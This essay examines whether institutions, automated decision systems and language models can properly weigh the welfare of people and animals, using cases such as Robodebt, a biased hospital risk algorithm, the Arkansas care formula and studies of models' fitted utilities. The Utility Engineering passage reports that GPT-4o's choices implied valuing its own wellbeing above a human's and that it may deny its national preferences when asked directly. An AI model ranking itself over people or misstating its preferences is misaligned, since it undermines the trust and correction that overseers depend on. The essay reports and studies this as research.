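Suppose a company owns cow 412's barn and forty others. Before it installed controllers, a clerk at head office sorted the herds using printed sensor readings and a rulebook that counted each day of pain as a $10 cost. He never saw a cow and wasn't allowed to depart from the rulebook. On the morning cow 412 limped, he would have sent for the vet on the same grounds as the controller. It seems odd to say that the company would have taken account of her interests but the controller didn't.

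The parity argument generalises this comparison. A company is neither alive nor sentient, so if it can weigh a cow's welfare properly, a machine may be able to do so too. Anyone who accepts institutions as decision-makers therefore needs a reason for rejecting machines other than their lack of life or sentience. This doesn't show that any existing machine weighs welfare well. List treats group agents as a special case of AI, with social instead of electronic hardware, which makes the comparison very close.

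A critic might reply that institutions have something like life, since a company stops existing unless it keeps earning money and replacing the people who leave. But a company near bankruptcy has more reason than a rich one to avoid spending the $150 on the vet. Its risk of failing doesn't make it better at weighing the cow's interests, just as needing electricity wouldn't make the controller better at it.

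The critic could instead accept that institutions can't weigh welfare either. That would imply that people should stop leaving decisions about welfare to courts, hospitals and animal welfare inspectorates, and few critics of automation want that. A more natural answer is that these institutions are staffed by people, who can weigh welfare themselves.

### The people inside an institution

As Semler points out, companies have conscious members. The dairy company's vet can walk into the barn, see that the rulebook has missed something and tell the board, whereas the controller has nobody inside it who could do this.

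In two notes to his paper, List considers the reply that a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do. He answers that it matters only whether the company responds, not how, and that a machine would just need a different mechanism. That seems right in principle, but he doesn't claim that anyone has built such a machine, and he concedes that building one would be difficult.

Courtenage thinks the members make a more fundamental difference. Suppose someone secretly manipulates a woman's beliefs and desires so that she can't conceive of doing anything except harming her neighbour. She does what she wants, but she isn't responsible, because somebody else gave her those desires. Courtenage argues that a machine's design has the same effect, since it determines what the machine seeks and how it judges its options. Letting the machine rewrite its program doesn't free it from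 that design, because it would judge the changes by standards that came from the original program. Adding a random element doesn't help either, since the designer included it and decided how the machine should use it.

A company also has a design, in its founding documents and policies, but it doesn't determine what the company's members want. A board may adopt an environmental policy because its members believe in it, even if the founders never thought about the environment. So, according to Courtenage, a company is partly free of its design and, unlike a machine, can be responsible for what it does.

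This argument is about blame, and a machine that nobody could blame might still weigh a cow's pain well. It also raises the question of how people differ from machines, since parents and teachers give children many of their values. Courtenage accepts that a person can be free enough despite such influences. He allows that a machine with a very general design might be free enough too, though he doesn't say how general it would have to be. A language model has a far less specific design than the face-recognition program he uses as an example, so this exception may be important.

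The clerk with the rulebook has free will and can feel, and he could complain or resign if he disagreed with the rules. But he never sees cow 412, so he has no occasion to disagree. An institution therefore needs at least one living person who sees the case and can change the outcome, not just living people on its staff.

### From officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two areas of Dutch government gradually removed officials who deal directly with the public and have discretion to decide how a rule applies to a particular person. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats.

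The officials who awarded student grants once had a great deal of discretion. They knew most of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. If a student's parents were shopkeepers without proper accounts, the officials estimated the family's income. But they could be unfair. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department decided that a student who arrived by car could afford to pay for his own education.

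The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so officials had less discretion. By the early 1980s, they mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Under a 1986 law, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. By the late 1990s, it was turning into a system-level one, in which no official handles individual cases and the main staff are those who design and maintain the system.

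Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Then cameras began photographing number plates, computers began issuing fixed fines, and the prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine for a missing sign. At first, the fine notice didn't include the collection agency's telephone number.

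Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this as well as losses. A computer doesn't look out of the window to see who has come by car, and they suggest that Weber would have welcomed the change. They also cite research that found the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when software supported the whole process. Most errors occurred where it supported only part of the process and officials relied on it too heavily.

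Some discretion remained, however, because someone who turns a law into a program has to decide what its vague terms mean. A Dutch court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules used in the grants program. A designer's choice affects every applicant, while a biased official affects only the people whose files he handles, and the designer usually meets none of the applicants. Bovens and Zouridis warn of "digital rigidity" and argue that ignoring somebody's circumstances can make a decision arbitrary, just as favouritism can. They recommend hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the program doesn't cover, and panels of citizens to review how the system works.

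They also observe that some laws are easier to automate than others. A law that sets a fixed fine for exceeding the speed limit by 15 kilometres an hour is easy to turn into a program, while one that only lists the interests an official must weigh is harder. Decisions about the welfare of an animal or a family often fall under the second kind of law.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people shouldn't have received. *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, says the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. When someone's reported income didn't match the tax office's records, and nobody had explained the difference, the department calculated a debt by averaging.

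A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but averaging spread her earnings evenly over a longer period, often the whole year. In an invented example with simplified benefit rules, a student works full time for 13 fortnights, earns $2,000 in each and claims no benefit. In the other 13 she studies, earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives $500 a fortnight. The rules let her earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every further dollar. She has followed the rules and owes nothing.

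Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this evenly, as if she had earned 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. On that basis, her benefit should have been 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450 lower each fortnight, so the government demands 13 × 450 = $5,850.

The calculation would be correct for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't have such steady earnings. Students' earnings are especially likely to be uneven, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to the legal magazine LSJ, officials had seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement. The new system in effect made recipients prove that they didn't owe the money.

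If they couldn't, the government could deduct the supposed debt from their current benefits, send debt collectors or take their tax refunds, as the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) recounts. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them faced demands for repayment, which brought in almost A$752 million, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

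People inside and outside the government objected. Lawyers at another department had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that victims, public servants and legal experts repeatedly raised concerns and that ministers dismissed or ignored them. That statement comes from the ministers' political opponents, but there is other evidence that the government was warned. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued. It also says that markers on vulnerable people's files, which should have kept some of them out of the scheme, often lapsed.

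The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. The next year it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging. The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses. According to the broadcaster SBS, her report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

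In the Netherlands, mostly during the 2010s, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare benefits. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of her share of the costs could lose the whole year's benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. Software helped choose which claims to check, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

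However, the all-or-nothing repayments came from the tax authority's reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo saying it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The law on these benefits had no general hardship clause until 2020, eighteen years after Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses.

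### Was the software to blame?

Both failures came mainly from human decisions rather than technical faults. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for a clerk to do on paper, and the computers did roughly what officials wanted. People decided to treat an average as proof of a debt and kept the scheme going after tribunals had rejected it. In the Dutch case, the repayment rule would have been just as harsh if officials had picked every family by hand, although the software made some families more likely to suffer from it.

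The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, of which only two are mainly about automated decisions. Those two include a clear path to review for people affected and a body to monitor and audit automated systems. Many of the others concern how the government handles warnings. For example, the *Report* recommends that proposals for new policies include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, that managers have a way to review and respond to what front-line staff tell them, and that senior staff spend some time serving the public.

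Robodebt was not literally rule by nobody either, since the Commission referred six people for investigation. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on them, came out more than six years after the government had stopped relying on averaging alone, so Arendt was right that it can be very hard to find someone who will answer for what a bureaucracy does.

Automation still made a difference. An official who had to speak to the student before sending a demand might have asked when she had worked, and would have seen from her payslips that she owed nothing. Robodebt removed that conversation in most cases, so it could send demands to far more people. This is some evidence that an institution's living members protect the people it makes decisions about.

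But many people in both institutions still understood what was going wrong, and their objections changed little for years. The Dutch judges had feelings and examined individual cases, yet they upheld the repayments. So the reply to the parity argument works only for institutions that let their members' objections affect what they do. A program could have flagged some of the same problems by setting aside every case in which earnings varied, or by alerting managers when tribunals kept cancelling its debts. It wouldn't have needed feelings to do this, but the managers would still have had to act on its alerts, and they had already ignored similar warnings from people.

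## How do automated systems represent interests, and what do they miss?

Robodebt went wrong because officials treated an average as what people had actually earned. Any program that makes decisions about welfare relies on stand-ins, since it works only with the quantities somebody supplies. Writing down what such a program is supposed to calculate helps show where they can fail.

### A weighted sum

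The simplest picture comes from utilitarian philosophy and welfare economics. The system estimates how each possible action would affect everyone it counts, multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total:

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × E[uᵢ(a)]

Here a is an action, and i stands for each being the system counts. uᵢ(a) is how well off being i would be after the action, wᵢ is the weight given to that being, and E takes the average over possible outcomes.

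Suppose cow 412 has just had a calf, and the controller must either separate them or leave them together for a few weeks. If they stay together, the calf drinks milk that the farm could have sold. The points in the table are invented. They show how much better or worse off each party would be than under separation, which scores zero.

| Keeping them together | Farmer | Cow 412 | Calf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
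| Everyone has a weight of 1 | −6 | +4 | +5 | +3 |
| The calf has a weight of 0.3 | −6 | +4 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| The calf is left out | −6 | +4 | | −2 |

With equal weights, the cow and calf stay together. They are separated if the weight given to the calf's interests falls below 0.4, or if nobody thought to include the calf.

How the controller measures welfare can also reverse the decision. If it measures the calf's welfare only by growth, it might record a gain of 1 instead of 5, and the total would be −1. How it treats uncertainty can do the same. The calf's 5 points might be an average of two equally likely possibilities, a gain of 10 and no gain. A controller that counts only proven benefits would enter 0 for the calf and separate the animals.

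Adding up welfare scores has problems even when the data are good. It assumes that a point for the farmer and a point for the calf measure the same amount of welfare, and there is no agreed way to check that. It also lets many small gains outweigh one terrible loss, which many philosophers reject. But it separates four decisions: who counts, what to measure, how much weight each party gets, and what to do about uncertainty. A mistake in any of them puts the calf in a different pen, so an observer can't tell from the outcome which decision was wrong.

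### When cost stands for need

Companies usually keep their algorithms secret, so outsiders can seldom tell which of these choices is at fault. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to one, which they studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that it applies this type of software to about 200 million people a year.

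Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program gave each patient a risk score, automatically selected those above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could enrol them.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at that point. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

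The program didn't use race. The problem was that it predicted medical costs instead of health needs. Its developers wanted to find patients with great needs, but insurance records don't measure need, so they used the next year's costs as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. The program predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

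But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Because less money went to the care of equally sick Black patients, an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate their needs. A barn controller would make the same mistake if it used past vet bills to estimate how ill each cow was, since a cow that nobody had ever treated would look healthy.

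To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs that differed only in what they predicted. They then looked at the patients each program placed in its highest-risk group.

| What the program predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
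| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, although it made the program somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

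*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the study examined one program at one medical centre. The manufacturer replicated the result, so the hospital was probably not unusual, though other programs may differ. The better target is also a proxy. A chronic condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so a patient who never sees a doctor may look healthy on this measure too.

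The doctors who made many of the final decisions could have corrected the error. They were living, sentient people who saw information from their patients' records and presumably cared about those patients. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection within each band of risk scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors weren't responsible for the whole gap, but a program with a better target would have corrected far more of the error than they did.

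### The Arkansas formula

Before 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care the state would give to people with severe disabilities. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the limit was 56 hours a week in the programme for younger recipients and 48 in the programme for the elderly. The state then brought in a formula that sorted 8,800 people into groups by their diagnoses and answers to questions about their needs, and most were limited to fewer than 40 hours a week.

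The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government approved its new care programme on the understanding that an "objective tool" would allocate hours of care. Officials argued that the nurses' discretion had invited favouritism. They also said that many people had gained hours, but didn't produce figures to show it.

*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article in The Verge, describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. A nurse had awarded her the maximum of 56 hours of care. In 2016 the formula gave her 32, although her condition hadn't improved. Assessors asked a long list of questions, but only about 60 items affected the result, and scoring three instead of four on one of them could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was accurate in a way but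 a very bad guide to how much help the person needed.

Recipients sued in state and federal courts. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from reducing the plaintiffs' hours. The plaintiffs said the formula had cut their care by an average of 43 per cent.

The worst errors came out in the federal case. Brant Fries, a health researcher who heads the organisation that designed the assessment, agreed in court to work through one woman's answers by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. A contractor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this omission had harmed about 19 per cent of recipients. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and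 mostly reduced their hours.

Until then, nobody at the department had noticed. The director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, according to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people whose hours had been cut. Nurses told recipients that the computer had made the decision. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, only nine won.

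In May 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the formula because it hadn't given the public adequate notice (Associated Press, 2018). The state then issued a new rule, and Womack (2019) dismissed its appeal in a second *Ledgerwood* opinion because there was nothing left to decide. Under a later settlement, people who appeal a cut keep their benefits during the appeal unless they choose not to (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2023).

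Fixing the code would not have settled whether the formula was fair. The formula determined how much care one group received relative to another, but officials decided how many hours were available. Someone who needed 56 hours and got 32 could have lost the difference because of a programming mistake, because nobody asked a relevant question, or because the state wanted to spend less. Advocates for disabled people in other states have suspected the last reason. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* quotes a critic of a related assessment in Nebraska who thinks its real purpose is to cut the budget.

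### Weights that nobody wrote down

An expert could find the missing diabetes rule in the Arkansas formula, but a language model has no list of interests and how much each one counts for an expert to inspect. It learns how people write about the pain of other people and animals from its training text, and developers then reward it for answers that human raters prefer.

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually ask raters to choose between pairs of answers. They use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely a rater is to choose one over the other. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. If A scores 1.1 higher than B, raters are predicted to choose A about 75 per cent of the time. The developers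 then adjust the language model to give answers with higher scores. If raters often prefer advice that mentions a cow's pain, the language model becomes more likely to mention it, even though nobody has decided how much a day of pain should count.

Developers also use written principles. In constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers using a principle and rewrites them. It also judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and developers use those judgments in place of some human ratings. A principle might require the model to avoid causing harm, but it usually won't specify how much harm to a calf would justify a gain to a farmer, so the model's training settles such questions implicitly, case by case.

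Researchers have to infer from a model's answers how much weight it gives to different interests. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) did this for people's time by asking models how much money would make an extra hour's wait for an appointment worthwhile. Most models gave a higher figure for medical appointments, which seems sensible, but a version of Llama gave the same figure for every type of appointment. Mentioning the person's gender changed most models' figures, often by nearly the same amount for a man as for a woman. It is hard to see why mentioning gender should change what an hour is worth.

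### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known study of this kind is about lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put the options in both orders and repeated the questions. They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model should prefer x to y with probability

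P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1.5 and 0.5 and each has a spread of 0.7, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

The fitted utilities matched the preferences of larger models more closely. The largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

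To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of people saved. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The same model's choices also implied a higher value for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

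The formula can make a small preference look very large. With invented figures of a = 0.5 and a gap of 1.15 in b, the rate is e^2.3, or about ten. Halving the gap lowers the rate to about three. Unlike the weighted sum, the curve also makes saving 20 people instead of 10 worth as much as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000, a difference that matters morally.

The results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries but let GPT-4o say it had no preference, the model valued all the lives equally. Without that option, it again ranked the countries. Rewording the question also made its preferences between nationalities and religions much weaker. Mazeika has said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to one.

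Supporters of the method can reply that a model with no preference should choose each country in a pair about half the time, so a consistent ranking suggests a preference. An employer who calls a man and a woman equally qualified but always picks the man when forced to choose has a bias worth knowing about. How much a model's bias matters depends on whether it will ever have to choose in this way. A hospital that asked a model to rank patients for a single bed would give it no neutral option, but might well let it reason first.

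Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, applied a similar method to newer models in 2025, and several studies from 2026 examine how stable such values are and whether they affect what models do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with the setting in which the model is deployed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found more stability. Across five rewordings, models' answers to a values questionnaire varied by 9.3 per cent relative to the average, and their decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5 per cent. However, the rewordings were meant to improve clarity, which is a much milder test than adding a neutral option.

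*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes they supposedly prefer. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of work, each with one piece linked to an outcome of high fitted utility and one to an outcome of low fitted utility, without knowing which was which. The main result was no detectable difference in quality. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a similar gap in research by Huang and colleagues, who found that different models state almost identical values but often don't act on them.

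So an exchange rate of ten to one summarises how GPT-4o answers one kind of question. It isn't a setting inside the model, as the $10 price for a day of pain is in the barn controller. That makes the number less alarming but the model harder to correct, because an engineer can't look up the rate in the model the way they can look up the price in the controller.

### Animals, who give no ratings

The people in Arkansas could phone a lawyer, but a calf can't complain about a formula or rate a model's answers, so its interests enter the calculation only if a human puts them there. Owe and colleagues describe the same problem in democracies, which count the views of citizens, and in welfare economics, which generally considers only human preferences. In both, an animal matters only as much as people care about it. Owe and colleagues mention proxy representation, in which someone speaks for those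 who can't, as people have proposed for future generations. A representative could easily infer that a chicken dislikes a cramped cage, but would have more trouble with abstract questions.

The philosopher Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics should include animals, which the field had paid very little attention to. Their case starts from sentience. If suffering is bad, the species of the sufferer isn't in itself a reason to discount it. AI also affects animals outside farms, as when a self-driving car may have to decide whether to brake for one. Language models can also repeat the way people write about animals, for example by treating pigs as food and dogs as companions.

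Leaving animals out isn't neutral, as the calf in the table shows. One might still object to developers giving animals more weight than the public does. Most people eat meat, and developers would be imposing their own ethics if they trained a model to add moral criticism to every chicken recipe. That worry is reasonable as far as lecturing is concerned. Democratic methods don't solve the problem by themselves. To correct biased values, Mazeika and colleagues propose training models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated using profiles from the US census. The assembly had no seats for animals, so the calf would still depend on the simulated citizens' sympathy.

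AnimalHarmBench, which Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues published in 2025, measures whether language models' answers increase or decrease the risk of harm to animals. The models respond to 1,850 titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 artificial questions, made by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations, including some about how much to pay to prevent harm. Other language models then judge the answers. Scores differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal. But they partly reflect how much weight the judges give to animals, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure in the models being tested.

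*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports utilities fitted to a DeepSeek model's forced choices. Saving sixty giraffes ranks above saving one human, and saving sixty humans ranks above both. Whether that gives giraffes too much or too little weight is an ethical question that measuring the model cannot answer.

### Poor specification, or something missing?

Cost-benefit analysts working for governments also use a weighted sum, with many of the same proxies. They often value a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives less weight to the poor because they have less to spend. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency abandoned a calculation that valued the lives of people over seventy at 37 per cent less than those of younger adults, after older Americans protested. Being alive and able to suffer didn't prevent the analysts from choosing that weight, or the developers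 of the hospital software from using cost to represent need.

Poor specification therefore explains most of these failures better than lifelessness does. Changing the hospital program's target removed most of the measured bias, even though the program was still non-living. In Arkansas, a version that accounted for diabetes already existed.

Brian Cantwell Smith would have replied that any specification will be wrong somewhere, and that the important thing is to notice when it is. The hospital program couldn't detect its own error because it was built only to predict cost. Most of the people closest to these systems didn't notice the errors either. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing risk scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, a check that a program could run every month. Somebody would first have to specify that a mismatch between the score and the patient's health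 counts as a failure. Somebody would likewise have to program the controller to measure the calf's welfare by more than its growth.

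## Can a system act on values it does not hold itself?

A defender of automation can accept that somebody has to tell the controller to measure the calf's welfare by more than its growth. On this view, people should supply the values, and the machine only has to carry them out. The farmer values cow 412, and the controller acts on the farmer's values without needing any of its own, much as a guide dog gets its owner to work without caring about the job. Jonas would call this serving a purpose without having one, and the defender can agree.

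### A thermometer, a trustee and an executor

A thermometer can show that a cow has a fever without being ill itself. In the same way, a controller might register pain without feeling any. But a thermometer doesn't make decisions, so somebody has to choose to measure temperature, and the farmer has to work out what 40 degrees means for this cow. Cows with milk fever can collapse soon after calving because the calcium in their blood has dropped. Despite the name, their temperature is usually normal or low, so a working thermometer gives no warning.

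A trustee is a closer comparison, because she makes decisions. Suppose the farmer dies and leaves the farm in trust for her grandson, on condition that the herd goes out to graze. The trustee may find the grandson tiresome and think grazing wastes money, but she can still run the farm well for him, in the way his grandmother wanted. If she closed the dairy only because she was a vegan, she would break the terms of the trust. Banks also act as trustees, so the law doesn't require a trustee to have feelings.

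The trustee doesn't share the grandmother's values, but she has others that keep her to the terms, such as honesty, professional pride or a fear of being sued. The controller has none of these. So the analogy shows that someone can act on values she doesn't hold, but not that something with no values can do so. The defender can answer that the grandson needs the trustee's honesty only because it stops her from cheating him when she could profit from it. If engineers could make a machine just as reliable by other means, he would lose nothing. That seems right, but the argument then depends on how reliable machines are.

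The trustee also has to deal with events the grandmother never thought about. In a drought, the grass dies, and cows left on a bare field will starve. The trustee considers why the grandmother wanted them to graze. If it was for the cows' sake, she brings them in and buys hay. If it was to sell the milk as organic, she might sell half the herd and keep the rest on the remaining grass. If she can't tell, she can ask a court for directions. A controller with the rule "cows graze from April to October" would leave them on the field. To do as well as the trustee, it would have to infer the rule's purpose, or detect that it couldn't and refer the decision to a person.

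An executor's job is narrower: to collect a dead person's property, pay the debts and give the rest to the people named in the will. If a farmer's will leaves her nephew a particular tractor, and she sold it before she died, he normally gets nothing, even if she was fond of him. A machine could do much of this work. But centuries of law govern what happens when a will has gaps, and an executor's task comes to an end. The controller sorts the herd every morning for years, with no comparable body of law to guide its decisions about lame cows. Its advantage over the executor is that the farmer is still alive and can correct it if she is paying attention.

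The drought is the hardest case for the defender, because carrying out the grandmother's values then requires understanding what they were for. Semler would say that a system without consciousness could have that understanding, and Véliz would deny it, but neither thinks a fixed list of instructions has it.

### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), whom Véliz was answering, argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality", and it is a stronger claim than the defender needs.

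They set three criteria for being an agent at all. Interactivity means responding to a stimulus by changing state, as the controller does when a new temperature reading arrives. Autonomy means being able to change state without a stimulus, for instance by starting the morning sort on its own clock. Adaptability means that experience can change the rules by which the system changes state. The controller with the fixed $10 price isn't adaptable, but it would be if it revised its sorting rules based on which cows recovered.

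Whether something meets the criteria depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961 and that consists of about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves, and Menace moves by drawing a bead at random. After each game, the operator removes the beads that Menace played if it lost, doubles them if it drew and quadruples them if it won, until losing moves have practically disappeared. Someone who watches a series of games sees a player that learns from experience, while someone who can also see into the boxes sees a simple, unchanging rule for adding and removing beads. Floridi and Sanders say that Menace is an agent at the first level of description but not at the second.

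Floridi and Sanders call an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital security camera. Both monitor a patient, choose between treatments and learn from earlier cases. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, and if the viewer can't tell which is which, Floridi and Sanders see no reason to call only one of them a moral agent. They accept that it would be ridiculous to blame a machine, but a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is a source of good even though it isn't responsible for its actions either.

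"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" defines good conduct as staying within a threshold. A hospital thermostat that monitored patients' wellbeing would be good if it kept the gap between their actual and desired wellbeing within an agreed tolerance. People set that tolerance using their own ethical judgement, so the machine's standard of goodness comes from them, even on a theory that treats machines as moral agents.

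Semler, who also defends moral agency without consciousness, considers this kind of account highly revisionary because it replaces the usual criteria with much looser ones. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses Floridi and Sanders's method against them. A user sees only what a program does, but its designer can also see the table of rules that controls it. If the program can't modify that table, the paper argues, it isn't a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. This argument fits the barn controller very well but fits a language model less well, because no designer wrote the model's numbers one by one, even though they usually stay fixed while people use it.

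Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, defends a view like Floridi and Sanders's. He argues that moral agency can't depend on inner states, because nobody can observe them even in other people. He also denies that something must be a moral patient to be a moral agent, as critics assume when they say a machine can't act morally because nothing matters to it. His point about other minds is weaker than it sounds. People can't observe one another's pain, but their similar bodies and shared evolutionary history give them good grounds to believe in it, and they have no such grounds for believing that a thermostat feels pain.

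Part of this dispute is about what "moral agent" means. By Floridi and Sanders's definition, an adaptable controller that took only the farm's money into account would be a moral agent, though a bad one. Meeting that definition wouldn't show that the controller should be in charge of a barn.

### Learning from ethicists

Other researchers tried to build machines that carry out human values in difficult cases. In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wrote MedEthEx, a program to advise on one medical dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should the worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision?

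Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection that is likely to kill him. A relative died soon after taking some medicine, and he now believes that any medicine would kill him too. The program compares the two options by how far each satisfies or violates three duties, on a scale from −2 to +2. With illustrative scores, the case looks like this:

| Duty | Try again | Accept his refusal | Difference |
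|---|---|---|---|
| Respect his autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Avoid harming him | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do him good | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The Andersons gave the program cases that ethicists had already decided, and it searched for a rule for trading off these duties that fitted their verdicts. The rule was, roughly, to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or sacrifice a great deal of good. The man's fear is distorting his judgement, so the program advises the worker to try again. If he refused because of lifelong religious beliefs, accepting would score +2 for autonomy and the difference would be −3. The program would then advise accepting his decision, although he would probably die. The Andersons reported that four training cases were enough to produce a rule that ethicists agreed with in the fourteen other possible combinations of scores.

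This is a fairly clear example of a system acting on values it does not hold. It has an advantage over a language model, because anyone can read the rule and argue with it. But somebody has to supply the scores, and the hardest part of this case is deciding whether the man's refusal is his own. If his brother is standing by the bed and answering for him, a nurse may notice and ask the brother to leave, whereas the program receives only a number for autonomy.

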